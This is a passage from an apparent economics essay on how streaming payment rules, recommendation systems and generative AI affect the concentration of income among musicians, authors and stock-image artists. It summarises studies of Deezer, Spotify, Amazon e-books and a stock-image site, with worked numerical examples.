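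Elberse has stronger evidence than the Rhapsody figures. She and her colleague Felix Oberholzer-Gee followed weekly sales of nearly 5,500 home videos from 2000 to 2005 and found that sales moved into the tail while the biggest hits also gained. The number of titles that sold only a few copies in a week almost doubled, and the number that sold none quadrupled. The number of titles that made up the top 10% of sales fell by more than half. Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that growth in the number of titles on the market did not explain these changes by itself.

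The blogger drew a similar conclusion from the dispute, suggesting that works in the middle were losing to both hits and niche works. He also argued that new genres are part of the long tail. A study of how sales divide among existing kinds of work will miss the value of a new kind, as blogs once were.

### What recommendations do

A recommendation system can give each person more variety and still make the market more concentrated. Suppose five listeners each play only a different local band, which the others have never heard. A service then recommends the same well-known singer to all of them, because it has the most data about her. Each listener now divides her time equally between two artists. But the singer has half of all plays, whereas no artist previously had more than a fifth. If the service had instead recommended each band to a different listener, variety would have grown without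 producing a star.

Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester (2011), in *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail*, found evidence that recommendations help niche products. They compared a clothing retailer's website with its traditional sales channel. Sales were less concentrated online even though both channels offered the same products at the same prices, so a larger selection could not explain the difference. Customers' use of search and recommendation tools was associated with a larger share of sales for niche products. The tools may not have caused this, since people who want unusual clothes may search more. Clothes also differ from songs in that people gain less from discussing them with others who own the same ones.

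Elberse, by contrast, found in her study of Quickflix that hits remained dominant online even where recommendation systems tried to promote obscure titles. Customers who rented from the least popular tenth of the catalogue still chose 34% of their DVDs from the most popular tenth and only 8% from the least popular. They also gave obscure titles lower ratings on average, whereas Anderson had expected niche works to satisfy people better because they suit narrower interests. Many obscure films are obscure because few people like them. Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite studies of books and wedding services in which recommendation systems strengthened both hits and niche works.

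A service's profits also influence what it recommends. Elberse notes that obscure products can carry higher margins than hits, which retailers often sell cheaply to attract customers. But she warns retailers not to steer people towards obscure products too often, because customers who dislike them may leave.

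## What streaming did to musicians' incomes

Music streaming has both the unlimited stock that Anderson expected to help niche works and the free copying that Rosen expected to help stars. After paying the monthly fee, a subscriber can play a famous song or an obscure one at no extra cost. A musician's income depends partly on what people play and partly on how the money from subscribers' fees reaches the performer.

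### Two ways to divide the fees

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2026), in *Monotonicity in streaming problems*, write the two main payment rules as formulas. Let F be the part of each fee that goes to royalties and m the number of subscribers, so that the service has F × m to share out. The pro-rata pool gives each artist the same share of this money as of all plays:

pro-rata payment to artist i = F × m × aᵢ / N

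Here aᵢ is the number of times that subscribers played artist i, and N is the number of plays on the whole service. User-centric payment divides one subscriber's fee at a time and adds up the results:

user-centric payment to artist i = F × Σⱼ (tᵢⱼ / sⱼ)

Here tᵢⱼ is the number of times subscriber j played artist i, sⱼ is subscriber j's total number of plays, and Σⱼ sums over all subscribers.

Suppose Ana and Ben each contribute $10 a month to royalties. Ana plays music all day, mostly by a star. Ben listens in the evening, and only to a folk singer.

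| | Ana's plays | Ben's plays | Pro-rata payment | User-centric payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 720 | 0 | $14.40 | $9.00 |
| Folk singer | 80 | 200 | $5.60 | $11.00 |

The star has 720 of the 1,000 plays, so the pro-rata pool gives her 72% of the $20, or $14.40. Under user-centric payment she receives $9 of Ana's $10 and nothing from Ben. The pool gives her $7.20 of Ben's money, although he never played her music.

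The folk singer does better under user-centric payment because her most loyal fan listens little, not because she is obscure. If Ana were the folk singer's fan and Ben the star's, user-centric payment would favour the star. So the rule helps niche artists only if their fans play less music in total than the average subscriber.

A pro-rata pool gives every play equal weight, while user-centric payment gives every subscriber equal weight. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero show that an artist can lose money under the user-centric rule even if her plays triple. Ten plays from a subscriber who plays 20 songs earn her half of a subscription fee, but 30 plays from a subscriber who plays 100 songs earn her only 30% of one.

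The same economists, Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), had earlier favoured the user-centric rule in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*. They argued that artists should receive at least the money paid by subscribers who play nobody else. The pro-rata pool fails this test in the example, since the folk singer gets $5.60 although Ben alone contributed $10. They also wanted a rule that limits fraud. Suppose a third subscriber contributes $10 and has a computer play his own track 9,000 times. With 90% of the 10,000 plays, he collects $27 of the $30 pool, whereas user-centric payment would give him at most his own $10 back. Deezer (2023), a French streaming service, classified about 7% of its streams in 2022 as fraudulent.

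Switching to user-centric payment would probably move less money than the debate suggests. Meyn and colleagues, whose work Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero review, used data on 3,326 listeners to estimate that it would redistribute nearly €170 million a year at Spotify, mostly from mainstream to niche genres. That is around 2% of Spotify's current payouts. A second study in the review, based on 427 million streams on a French service, found that user-centric payment would weaken the superstar effect and favour songs people choose themselves over songs that playlists suggest to them.

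Alexis Lanternier, Deezer's chief executive, says that streaming services all began with the pro-rata rule because it seemed simple. Spotify still uses it, but Deezer has been moving away from it. Under rules that Deezer (2023) developed with Universal Music, songs that fans actively engage with count for more, and no subscriber can add more than 1,000 streams a month to the pool. Music Business Worldwide explains that if someone plays 2,000 tracks, each play counts as half a stream. The cap limits how much of other subscribers' fees heavy listeners can direct to the artists they play. But a subscriber who plays 200 tracks still has only a fifth as much influence over how the pool is divided as one who plays 1,000. In January 2025 Deezer extended the system to songwriters' and publishers' royalties in France, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer partners with Sacem to adopt artist-centric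 payment model for publishing rights*.

In December 2026 Lanternier announced that Deezer could move fully to user-centric payment by the end of 2027. *Deezer-CEO will bis Ende 2027 auf User Centric umstellen können* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that about a third of Deezer's label partners have agreed, whereas *Deezer veut changer la façon dont les artistes sont payés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Deezer already distributes about a third of its royalties this way and that the major labels have not confirmed the date. Deezer has tried to persuade rights holders for nearly ten years. It pays out 70% of its revenue under either rule, so a switch only moves money between rights holders, and those who would lose money must consent.

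### Where the plays go

Luminate, a US company that supplies the data behind the Billboard charts, counted 253 million tracks and 5.1 trillion audio streams worldwide in 2025. According to its *2025 Year-End Music Report*, 120.5 million of those tracks had ten streams or fewer, including about 55 million with none. The 65 million tracks with one to ten streams had at most 652 million streams in total, fewer than any one of the 29 songs that passed a billion.

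| Streams in 2025 | Number of tracks | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 12,300 | 19–40% |
| 1 million to 50 million | 541,000 | 49.4% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 28.8 million | 11–32% |
| 1,000 or fewer | 223.8 million | Less than 1% |

Luminate gives an exact share only for the second row. The other rows show ranges calculated from the number of tracks in each Luminate tier and the fewest or most streams a track in that tier can have. Even at the low end of these ranges, the tracks in the top two rows, about 0.2% of the total, get more than two-thirds of all streams.

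The 541,000 tracks in the second row averaged about 4.7 million streams each. At the usual estimate of 0.3 to 0.5 cents per stream, such a track would earn its rights holders between $14,000 and $23,000 in a year, a useful sum for a singer who owns her recordings. These tracks account for nearly half of all listening. They are much more popular than the average track, but most are far from being superstar hits.

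The biggest hits' share of streams has fallen. Ingham (2026), in *Scared Hitless?*, calculated that the ten most-streamed songs in the United States took 0.42% of US streams in 2025, about half the top ten's share in 2019. Because this measure follows a fixed number of songs, a growing catalogue of unplayed tracks cannot distort it. One weak year may explain part of the drop, since the most popular song of 2025, Alex Warren's "Ordinary", had 746 million US streams, while the top song of 2023 had just over a billion.

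Much of the lost share went to older songs. More than 75% of US streams in 2025 were of music over 18 months old, the highest share so far. Music from the 1980s and 1990s rose from 6.9% of streams to 9.7% in one year. Fleetwood Mac's 1977 song "Dreams" was the 28th most-streamed song in the country. These age figures cover only the 500,000 most popular tracks, so the songs that gained were themselves successful. A new singer in a record shop competed mainly with whatever else was in stock, but on a streaming service she also competes with the best-loved songs of the past 50 years. This puts new stars at a disadvantage, but it does not eliminate stars.

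### Spotify's top earners

Figures for individual songs are an imperfect guide to income because one artist can have many songs. Spotify publishes figures by artist, and Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) compares them with those for 2017. These figures cover royalties for both recordings and compositions, before labels and publishers take their shares.

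| Royalties generated in a year | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 | 230% |
| More than $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 | 245% |
| More than $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 | 220% |
| More than $1 million | 460 | 1,540 | 230% |
| More than $5 million | 50 | 230 | 360% |
| More than $10 million | 10 | 80 | 700% |

Spotify paid out a little over $11 billion in 2025, and the table gives a minimum for the top artists' share. The 80 artists above $10 million generated at least $800 million, the 150 between $5 million and $10 million generated at least $750 million, and the remaining 1,310, at $1 million or more each, generated at least $1.31 billion. Together these 1,540 artists generated at least $2.86 billion, or 26% of the total. The real share must be higher, since few artists generated exactly the minimum for their group. If the three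 groups averaged $15 million, $7 million and $2 million, the share would be 44%.

More than 80% of the artists above $1 million in 2025 have never had a song in Spotify's daily global top 50. An artist who accounts for 1% of listening among 1% of the audience has one ten-thousandth of all plays, and that share of $11 billion is $1.1 million.

The figures also seem to conflict. The number of artists grew fastest above the highest income thresholds, but Sam Duboff, a Spotify executive, points out that the 100,000th-ranked artist's income rose about twentyfold between 2015 and 2025, three times as fast as the 10th-ranked artist's.

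The number of artists earning more than a fixed sum can grow much faster than the income at any given rank. In 2017, 50 artists generated more than $5 million, and ten of them generated more than $10 million. If every artist's income had then doubled, all 50 would have passed $10 million. The number above $10 million would have risen fivefold, although no artist had gained relative to any other.

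Lower down, a much larger rise in income moves fewer artists past a threshold. The 91,200th artist generated about $1,000 in 2017, and the 81,100th generated about $10,000 in 2025, so income around that rank rose nearly tenfold. But in 2017 only about four times as many artists generated over $1,000 as over $10,000, so even a tenfold rise for everyone would have increased the number above $10,000 only about fourfold.

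Incomes at the lower ranks thus grew faster in percentage terms, but the stars gained far more in dollars. The 100,000th-ranked artist gained less than $7,000 over the decade, while the 10th must have gained at least $8 million.

### Who counts as an artist

A popular summary of streaming is that 1% of artists get 90% of the plays. The figure comes from Alpha Data, a US analytics firm. According to The Music Network's *About 1% of artists generate 90% of all music streams*, Alpha Data counted 1.6 million artists who had put music on streaming services in the previous 12 months and found that about 16,000 of them had 90% of the streams. Spotify's own figures from around the same time, 2020, were similar, with 43,000 artists out of 3 million.

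That percentage depends on how many people upload music, just as the share of the top 1% of songs depends on the size of the catalogue. About 13 million people have uploaded at least one track to Spotify, and nearly 8 million of them have released fewer than ten songs. Spotify estimates that only 250,000 are professional musicians or hope to become one.

| Who counts as an artist | Number | Share above $10,000 in 2025 | Share above $1 million |
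|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who has uploaded a track | 13 million | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Anyone who has released at least ten songs | About 5 million | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| Professional or aspiring, by Spotify's estimate | 250,000 | 32% | 0.6% |

The last row makes Spotify look better than it should. The company chose 250,000 as a number between the 288,000 artists who have at least ten songs and average 10,000 or more listeners a month, and the 218,000 who listed a concert or online event in 2025. The first count leaves out most musicians who fail, such as a singer who has worked for years and has 5,000 monthly listeners, and this raises the success rate.

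The 1% claim is roughly right about everyone who uploads music, but it is a poor guide to a working musician's prospects. Royalties are still highly concentrated even on Spotify's narrow definition, since 0.6% of its 250,000 artists generated at least a quarter of all royalties.

Counting the people who can live from their music avoids having to define an artist. *Music creators' earnings in the digital era*, a study by Hesmondhalgh, Osborne and colleagues for the UK's Intellectual Property Office, sets the threshold for a sustainable living at about one million UK streams a month. About 720 UK artists may have reached it in 2020, according to the University of Leeds' *Music streaming 'dominated by top artists'*.

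### From the subscription to the performer

Spotify's artist figures count the money that plays generate, which is often several times what the performer receives. The best public evidence on the difference comes from a 2022 study of music streaming by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. According to the study's *Executive summary* (2022), streaming services kept 32% of revenue in 2021, while 53% went to recording rights and 15% to publishing rights, which cover the music and lyrics. Under the major labels' contracts, performers received an average of about 26% of the recording money.

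Out of every £10 of streaming revenue, the service keeps £3.20, publishers and songwriters share £1.50, and £5.30 goes to the recording. A performer with an average major-label contract gets £1.38 of that £5.30, and the label keeps £3.92. If she released the song herself through a DIY distributor, she would get the whole £5.30 and pay the distributor a fixed fee. The CMA estimated that 12 million streams a year could earn an artist around £12,000, and fewer than 1% of artists get that many streams.

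The performer may also have to wait for her £1.38. A label usually pays an advance and then keeps her royalties until they have repaid it. At the CMA's rate of about £1 per thousand streams, an artist needs 50 million streams to repay a £50,000 advance. If her royalties never cover it, the label generally bears the loss.

The labels defend their share mainly by pointing to this risk. According to the CMA's *Music and streaming final report*, only 30–40% of the major labels' active UK artists were profitable, and the labels expected another 5–10% to become so within five years. So part of what a label earns from a star is a quasi-rent that repays its spending on other artists. To see whether anything was left over, the CMA compared the labels' profits with the capital they had invested. From 2019 to 2021, Sony and Warner together earned an average return of 10–20% a year on their UK recording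 businesses, above the 9% that the labels themselves estimated investors required.

That gap suggests some rent, but the comparison is weak. Warner's figure leaves out some of its central costs, and Universal, the largest label, valued its assets too low in its accounts for a credible estimate. The CMA found no evidence of profits far above the cost of capital over a long period.

How streaming revenue is divided depends much on bargaining power. The three major labels received 73% of UK streaming payments for recordings in 2021, and a service missing any one of their catalogues would be hard to sell. Between 2008 and 2021, the recording share of streaming revenue rose from 51% to 53%, the publishing share rose from 8% to 15%, and the services' share fell from 41% to 32%. The CMA expects any further large increase for songwriters to come out of the recording share, which the labels are in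 a strong position to defend.

Performers' contract terms have also improved a little. The average royalty rate in major labels' contracts with new artists rose from 19.7% in 2012 to 23.3% in 2021, and the share of contracts that gave the label permanent ownership of the recordings fell from 66% to about 26%. Artists who have already built an audience online can bargain harder, and they can distribute their music themselves instead of signing with a label.

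Whether streaming made musicians poorer depends on which year is used for comparison. UK recorded music revenue, after inflation, fell from £1.9 billion in 2001 to £0.8 billion in 2015, largely because of piracy, then recovered to £1.1 billion by 2021 as people took up streaming. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues found that royalties to performers and studio producers from sales, downloads and streaming fell by 41% in real terms between 2000 and 2019. Most of that fall happened before streaming became the main way to listen, so it was due more to piracy than to streaming.

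A comparison with 2015 gives a different reason for musicians' complaints. Revenue rose by more than a third, but the number of artists releasing music doubled from 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020, so average revenue per artist fell by roughly 30%. This market dilution happened before generative AI could make a convincing song. Listeners benefited, because the price of an individual subscription fell by more than 20% in real terms between 2009 and 2021 while the catalogue grew.

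### When a platform supplies the music

Streaming services can also change who gets paid by choosing what people hear. *Independent v major record labels* (Mariuzzo and Ormosi, 2022) compared Spotify streams for 190 British artists on major labels and 346 on independent ones. Very large hits were relatively more common among the major-label songs, even when the comparison was between releases by the same artists on both kinds of label. The researchers suspect that major labels get more places on playlists, but they cannot prove it with their data, and another study found no bias against independent labels on one of Spotify's best-known playlists. Mariuzzo and Ormosi also cite Marc Bourreau and Germain Gaudin's argument that streaming services have a reason to recommend cheaper content.

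Streaming services can most easily substitute cheaper tracks in background music, because someone who puts on a playlist to sleep or study rarely checks who is playing. In *The Ghosts in the Machine*, a December 2024 article in Harper's Magazine, the journalist Liz Pelly reported that Spotify did this through a programme called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies paid musicians to record ambient, jazz and other mood music and supplied it to Spotify on cheaper terms, and Spotify's staff added the tracks to its playlists. Spotify has denied inventing fake artists, but it didn't need to invent any for this programme because the production companies supplied the music.

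Suppose a service has $100 million in revenue and pays $70 million of it in royalties. It then moves 10% of listening to tracks for which it pays half the usual rate. The other rights holders now receive $63 million, the suppliers of the cheap tracks get $3.5 million, and the service keeps an extra $3.5 million. Subscribers pay the same as before. If the service owned the tracks, it would keep the whole $7 million, less the cost of making them.

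Musicians can gain from cheap tracks if those tracks do not reduce the royalty pool. In 2023, recordings of rain, white noise and similar sounds made up about 2% of Deezer's streams, and Deezer planned to replace them with its own recordings, which would earn no royalties. If the pool stayed at 70% of revenue, the people who uploaded the noise would lose their royalties, and that money would go to the other 98% of streams, raising the payment for each by about 2%.

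The payment rule also matters. Under a pro-rata pool, a subscriber who leaves piano music playing all night adds hundreds of streams, which are paid for partly from the fees of people who never play it. Under user-centric payment, a platform's cheap piano tracks could displace royalties only from the fees of people who listened to them.

Musicians whose listeners don't know their names are the most exposed to this kind of replacement, because nobody will cancel a subscription when they disappear from a playlist. The major labels are better protected because, according to Mariuzzo and Ormosi, their contracts with Spotify include minimum payments even if people play less of their music. An independent pianist probably has no such guarantee.

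## What AI-made books, images and songs have done to markets so far

The cheap piano tracks on Spotify's mood playlists still needed pianists, but with generative AI one person can make a song, a stock photograph or a novel in under an hour and offer it for sale beside human work. Books provide the most detailed evidence of how this affects markets, because almost anyone can publish an e-book on Amazon and researchers can compare a book's text with its sales.

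### How many books contain AI text

Publishers and authors released about 100,000 e-books a month on Amazon in 2020 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. To find out how much of this growth came from AI, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram Labs' AI detector. They found almost no AI text in books from before 2023. The share of new books with some AI text reached 30% during 2023 and passed 60% during 2025. This is roughly consistent with the growth in releases, since if people still wrote about 100,000 books a month, AI would account for about two-thirds of the total. Growth was fastest in practical non-fiction, with nine times as many travel titles and five times as many self-help titles in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022.

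Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked at fiction. They examined 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy, which they drew at random from those released between January 2023 and March 2026, after leaving out titles that hardly sold at all. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales figures. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram's software, which splits it into passages and labels each one. A novel's score is

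AI score = 100 × (passages not labelled "human written") / (all passages)

Chakrabarty and colleagues classed novels by score as having no AI text (zero), light AI text (up to 25%) or substantial AI text (above 25%). None of the books carried a statement on whether AI had helped to write them. The table gives each group's share of sales up to 90 days after release.

| | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% of titles |
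|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Over more than three years of pooled data, the average novel with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average novel with none. The AI-heavy novels' share of copies sold in the sample, which doesn't cover all e-books on Amazon, rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

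Estimates like these depend on AI detectors, whose accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews. In Pangram's own tests, its software wrongly flagged only 0.04% of human texts. But a novel contains many passages, and one flagged passage is enough to move it out of the "no AI text" group. If the same error rate applied to each of 200 passages, about 8% of wholly human novels would be misclassified as having light AI text. Such errors are much less likely to put a human novel in the group with substantial AI text. When Chakrabarty and colleagues varied the 25% cutoff between 10% and 50%, AI-heavy novels always had a smaller share of revenue than of titles.

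### Do human authors earn less?

Chakrabarty and colleagues call their findings dilution, because the number of cheap books grew faster than readers' spending. From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the number of sampled titles with sales in the quarter grew 19.2-fold but their revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half.

Part of that fall would have happened without AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it includes three months of releases in the first quarter and more than three years of releases in the last. If authors had released the same number of novels every quarter, the catalogue would still have grown 13-fold. It grew 38.3-fold, so releases averaged about three times their initial rate. Older books also tend to sell fewer copies than new ones, so revenue per title falls as a catalogue ages.

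A fairer test compares books at the same age. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured each book's revenue in its first 90 days. They found that, compared with books released in 2023, those released in 2024 earned more and those released in 2025 earned less. Revenue fell in six of the eight genres.

Even this decline need not mean that any human author lost money. Suppose 100 human novels earn $1,000 each, and 100 AI novels are then added that earn $100 each. The average falls from $1,000 to $550, even though the human novelists earn the same as before. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only novels with no AI text. Among these, revenue per book still fell in seven of the eight genres, so adding low-earning AI novels to the average cannot fully explain the decline.

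The cause is still uncertain. Chakrabarty and colleagues had no comparable group of books that AI could not affect, so they describe their comparisons as associational. Readers may have spent less on self-published fiction for other reasons, or more human novelists may have started publishing. Some successful authors may also have begun to use AI, which would move their books out of the "no AI text" group and lower its average.

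Their best evidence for dilution is that human authors fared worse where AI spread further. Novels with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 positions among the sampled books in the genres and months with the fewest AI releases, and about 63% in those with the most. But a human novel can lose its position without losing sales, because there are only 25 positions. Stronger evidence comes from fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, which AI reached latest and least. Revenue per human novel there rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, so a general slump in self-publishing is unlikely to explain why human authors fared worse elsewhere. This is only one group of genres, though, and a fashion for fantasy would also have raised revenue there.

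Subscriptions may make dilution worse. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription service, lets readers borrow as many books as they like for a monthly fee, so they can try an unknown author at no extra cost. In genres where more novels were available on Kindle Unlimited, human novels' lead over AI-heavy ones was about eight percentage points smaller in both copies and revenue. The sales data do not separate borrowed copies from bought ones, so the revenue figures may overstate what readers paid.

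Reimers and Waldfogel reached a more reassuring conclusion about human authors. They followed all 479,650 books released in eight narrow subcategories from 2008 to 2025 and found that authors who were already publishing before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards. In the newest version of the study, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they add that the number of books these authors publish without AI has remained stable. Across all Amazon categories, human-written books also attracted about as many ratings as before.

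The two studies measure different things. An author can publish as many novels as before and earn less from each, and ratings reflect readership rather than income. Reimers and Waldfogel also cover everything from cookbooks to test preparation, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues chose a kind of fiction where they expected AI to spread early. Chakrabarty and colleagues' averages are also sensitive to a few very successful books, while Reimers and Waldfogel use a logarithmic measure that gives such books less weight. Both studies could be right if AI has made large successes rarer for human self-publishers but left the typical book's readership unchanged. The evidence of lost income is strongest for self-published genre novelists and does not yet extend to authors in general.

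### The middle and the top of the book market

Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books attracted about 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month. Much of this gap comes from who uses AI. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contain AI text, compared with about 10% of books by authors who were already active. When the same author published both kinds of book, the AI book still attracted fewer ratings, but the gap was 35% to 40% as large and has narrowed each year since 2023.

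A flood of weaker books can still add some that people want to read. Suppose a category receives 1,000 new books a month and 300 find a modest readership. If AI raises the number of new books to 3,000 and 500 do, the success rate falls from 30% to 17%, but readers have 200 more books they enjoy. Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern. In categories where releases grew fastest, books ranked below about 200th among each month's new releases had more readers than books at the same rank used to have, but books in the top 200 did not.

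So far, the extra AI books have improved the middle of the market and left the top about as good as before, whereas Aguiar and Waldfogel found that cheap recording brought surprise hits. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised readers' surplus from new releases by about 7% in 2025, with a range of 3% to 10% depending on how readily readers switch between books. The first version of their study, from January 2026, put the eventual gain at 25% to 50%. The lower figure rests on better data, because they had since checked individual books for AI text, but the size of the revision shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

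A few AI-heavy novels have become hits. The most successful one that Chakrabarty and colleagues identified sold 80,431 copies in its first year and took in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. Eight books under one author's name brought in $1.7 million. One hit can be worth far more than many mass-produced books. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a press report about a romance author, Coral Hart, who released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel.

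Many authors who keep using AI nevertheless publish rapidly. Of the 385 author names that released more AI-heavy novels after their first, 287 increased their monthly output, and the most productive quarter of the 385 wrote about 60% of those later novels. These numbers may understate how concentrated output is, because one person can use several names. AI-heavy novels thus also show a superstar pattern, in which a few sell well and most sell little.

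The successful AI novels also reuse more language from existing books. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for expressions of at least five words that appear in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge collection of web text. These expressions made up 45% of the text of the 50 top-earning AI-heavy novels, 38% of the 50 top-earning novels without AI, and 19% of prize-winning fiction. Among AI-heavy bestsellers, the share rose with revenue. The measure cannot show that a model copied any particular book.

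Famous novelists hardly appear in this study, because traditional publishers released only about 0.3% of the sampled books. The study is therefore better evidence on whether AI can produce a successful self-published author than on whether it can take readers from famous ones. Most of the authors who lost ground had no publisher to promote them, and among self-published books, human novels still made up nearly three-quarters of the best-selling 5%.

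### Stock images

Images allow a better test of cause and effect, because a large stock-image site opened some subjects to AI and kept others closed. Journalists, bloggers and companies pay the site a monthly fee for a set number of images, and every image has the same price. On a $30 plan for ten images, the artist earns about $1 for each image a customer uses. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site still barred AI-made news images and AI images of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns.

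Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used this rule to form two groups. They collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms. Of these terms, 395 were brand names such as Starbucks and Gucci, where buyers would find almost no AI images. The others were ordinary subjects such as "tennis ball". Goldberg and Lam then estimated

effect of AI = (change in ordinary subjects) − (change in branded subjects)

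Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If sales of tennis-ball pictures rise by 10% while sales of Starbucks pictures rise by 4%, the estimated effect of AI is the difference, six percentage points. A change across the whole site, such as a fall in advertising, would have affected both groups. The table shows the effects from the seventh month after the announcement.

| | All images | Images made without AI |
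|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | −20% |
| Artists adding images each month | +89% | −22% |
| Images sold | +48% | −32% |

*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) gives 78% for new images and 39% for sales. These are the study's logarithmic estimates, equivalent to the larger percentages in the table.

Sales of human-made images fell by a larger percentage than the number of artists, so the average remaining artist sold roughly 12% fewer. Some artists left before AI images could have reduced their sales much. Human output fell by about 14% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, perhaps because artists expected lower sales.

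Weaker artists were more likely to leave. Goldberg and Lam trained software on older images to predict from an image's appearance how likely it was to sell. By this measure, the remaining human images were slightly better than before. Human artists' sales also became more concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of sellers' percentage shares, so that ten equal sellers score 1,000. The score for human artists rose by about 540 points. Starting from the average in the data, about 1,400, that is like going from seven equal sellers to five. The leading human artists gained a larger share of a smaller human market, so they did not necessarily earn more.

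Buyers gained more choice. The AI images differed from what the site already offered, and the variety of new images rose by about 6%, even though the variety of human-made ones fell by about 4%. The AI images were labelled and easy to ignore, so the increase in sales suggests that many buyers found them useful. But buyers pay by subscription, so the site's revenue may not have risen as much as the number of images sold, which rose by 48%.

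Goldberg and Lam warn that small, niche subjects are particularly at risk, because AI images arrived fastest there and a human image's chance of selling fell most. But human artists' output and sales fell more in larger subjects, where their sales dropped 38%, compared with 23% in smaller ones. Human artists fared somewhat better with pictures of people. The site requires permission from anyone whose likeness appears in an image, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule helps human photographers distinguish their work.

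This is stronger evidence than the book studies provide, but AI may have indirectly affected the comparison group too. If photographers who lost sales of tennis-ball pictures began to photograph Starbucks shops, the branded subjects would gain images and the method would overstate human losses. Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they gave more weight to branded subjects whose images looked least like those in the ordinary subjects. Their data also show only whether an image has ever sold, not how often.

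Stock images are a poor guide to superstars. Buyers prefer pictures that nobody else has used, 73% of the images in the data had never sold, and the site charges the same price for every artist's work. Joint consumption and social value therefore matter little, and an artist's name probably matters less than whether the picture fits the article. The study is more relevant to an anonymous pianist on a sleep playlist than to a singer with fans.

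In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art where names and characters matter more. Most of its established artists did not take up AI as their main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, the illustrators among them posted much less, and their work got less attention from viewers. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic has to keep the same style from one picture to the next. Illustrators cut back most when they drew characters from series that attracted many AI images, such as Pokémon. Those more exposed to AI responded by drawing characters from a wider range of series and avoiding the tags that AI images used.

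Fewer uploads to one site do not necessarily mean fewer jobs for artists. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found that the early evidence fits a shift in artists' tasks better than immediate harm to their employment, although that could change as more companies adopt AI. An illustrator who sells fewer stock images may find other work, so the fall in her sales on one site is an upper limit on the income she has lost.

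### Songs

Large numbers of AI-made songs are being released, but the best available figures suggest that people listen to them little. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone used computers to play them and collect royalties. If 85% of their streams are still fraudulent, real people's streams of AI tracks make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

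Under a pro-rata pool, successful fraud takes the same percentage from every artist. If fake streams make up 2% of the total, an artist who would have received $1 million loses $20,000 and one who would have received $1,000 loses $20, so their relative earnings don't change. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments, so AI tracks there can have diverted very little money so far.

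Deezer's policy also holds down listening to AI tracks. The service excludes tracks that its software identifies as AI-generated from automatic recommendations and editors' playlists, and had done this to more than 42 million tracks by August 2026. Listeners can still search for them, but unknown artists, human or not, depend heavily on recommendations. The 1% to 3% figure is therefore weak evidence of what people would play on a service that treated AI songs like any others. It does not show what would happen if a service filled its own mood playlists with AI tracks to save royalties, as it could also do with cheap human recordings.

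The figures leave out songs that musicians made partly with AI. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells its detection software to other companies. It quotes a forecast by CISAC, an international body for authors' and composers' royalty societies, that AI could put nearly 25% of creators' revenues at risk by 2028. Deezer's streams don't yet show an effect close to that size.

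### A hollow middle or a longer tail

Two economic models make different predictions about where this leads. Yukun Zhang, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is an author of both. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, AI drives out human work of middling quality. A person's cost of making a work of quality q is ½γq², where γ sets how quickly the cost rises with quality. AI costs very little, but the quality of its work cannot exceed a fixed maximum.

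Suppose that γ is $1 and that AI can make a work of quality 5 and sell it for $1. A person needs $18 to make a work of quality 6 and $50 to make one of quality 10. A buyer who values each unit of quality at $5 can get quality 5 from AI for $1, so she will pay at most $6 for a human work of quality 6, which costs $18 to make. Another buyer values each unit at $12. Quality 10 offers him five more units than AI does, worth $60, so he will pay up to $61, which covers the human creator's $50. But he would pay only $13 for quality 6. Human works just above AI's maximum quality therefore disappear, while much better ones survive.

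The model also assumes that all consumers, including those who buy only human work, must spend effort sorting through AI works. If this takes enough effort, more AI makes society worse off even though prices fall.

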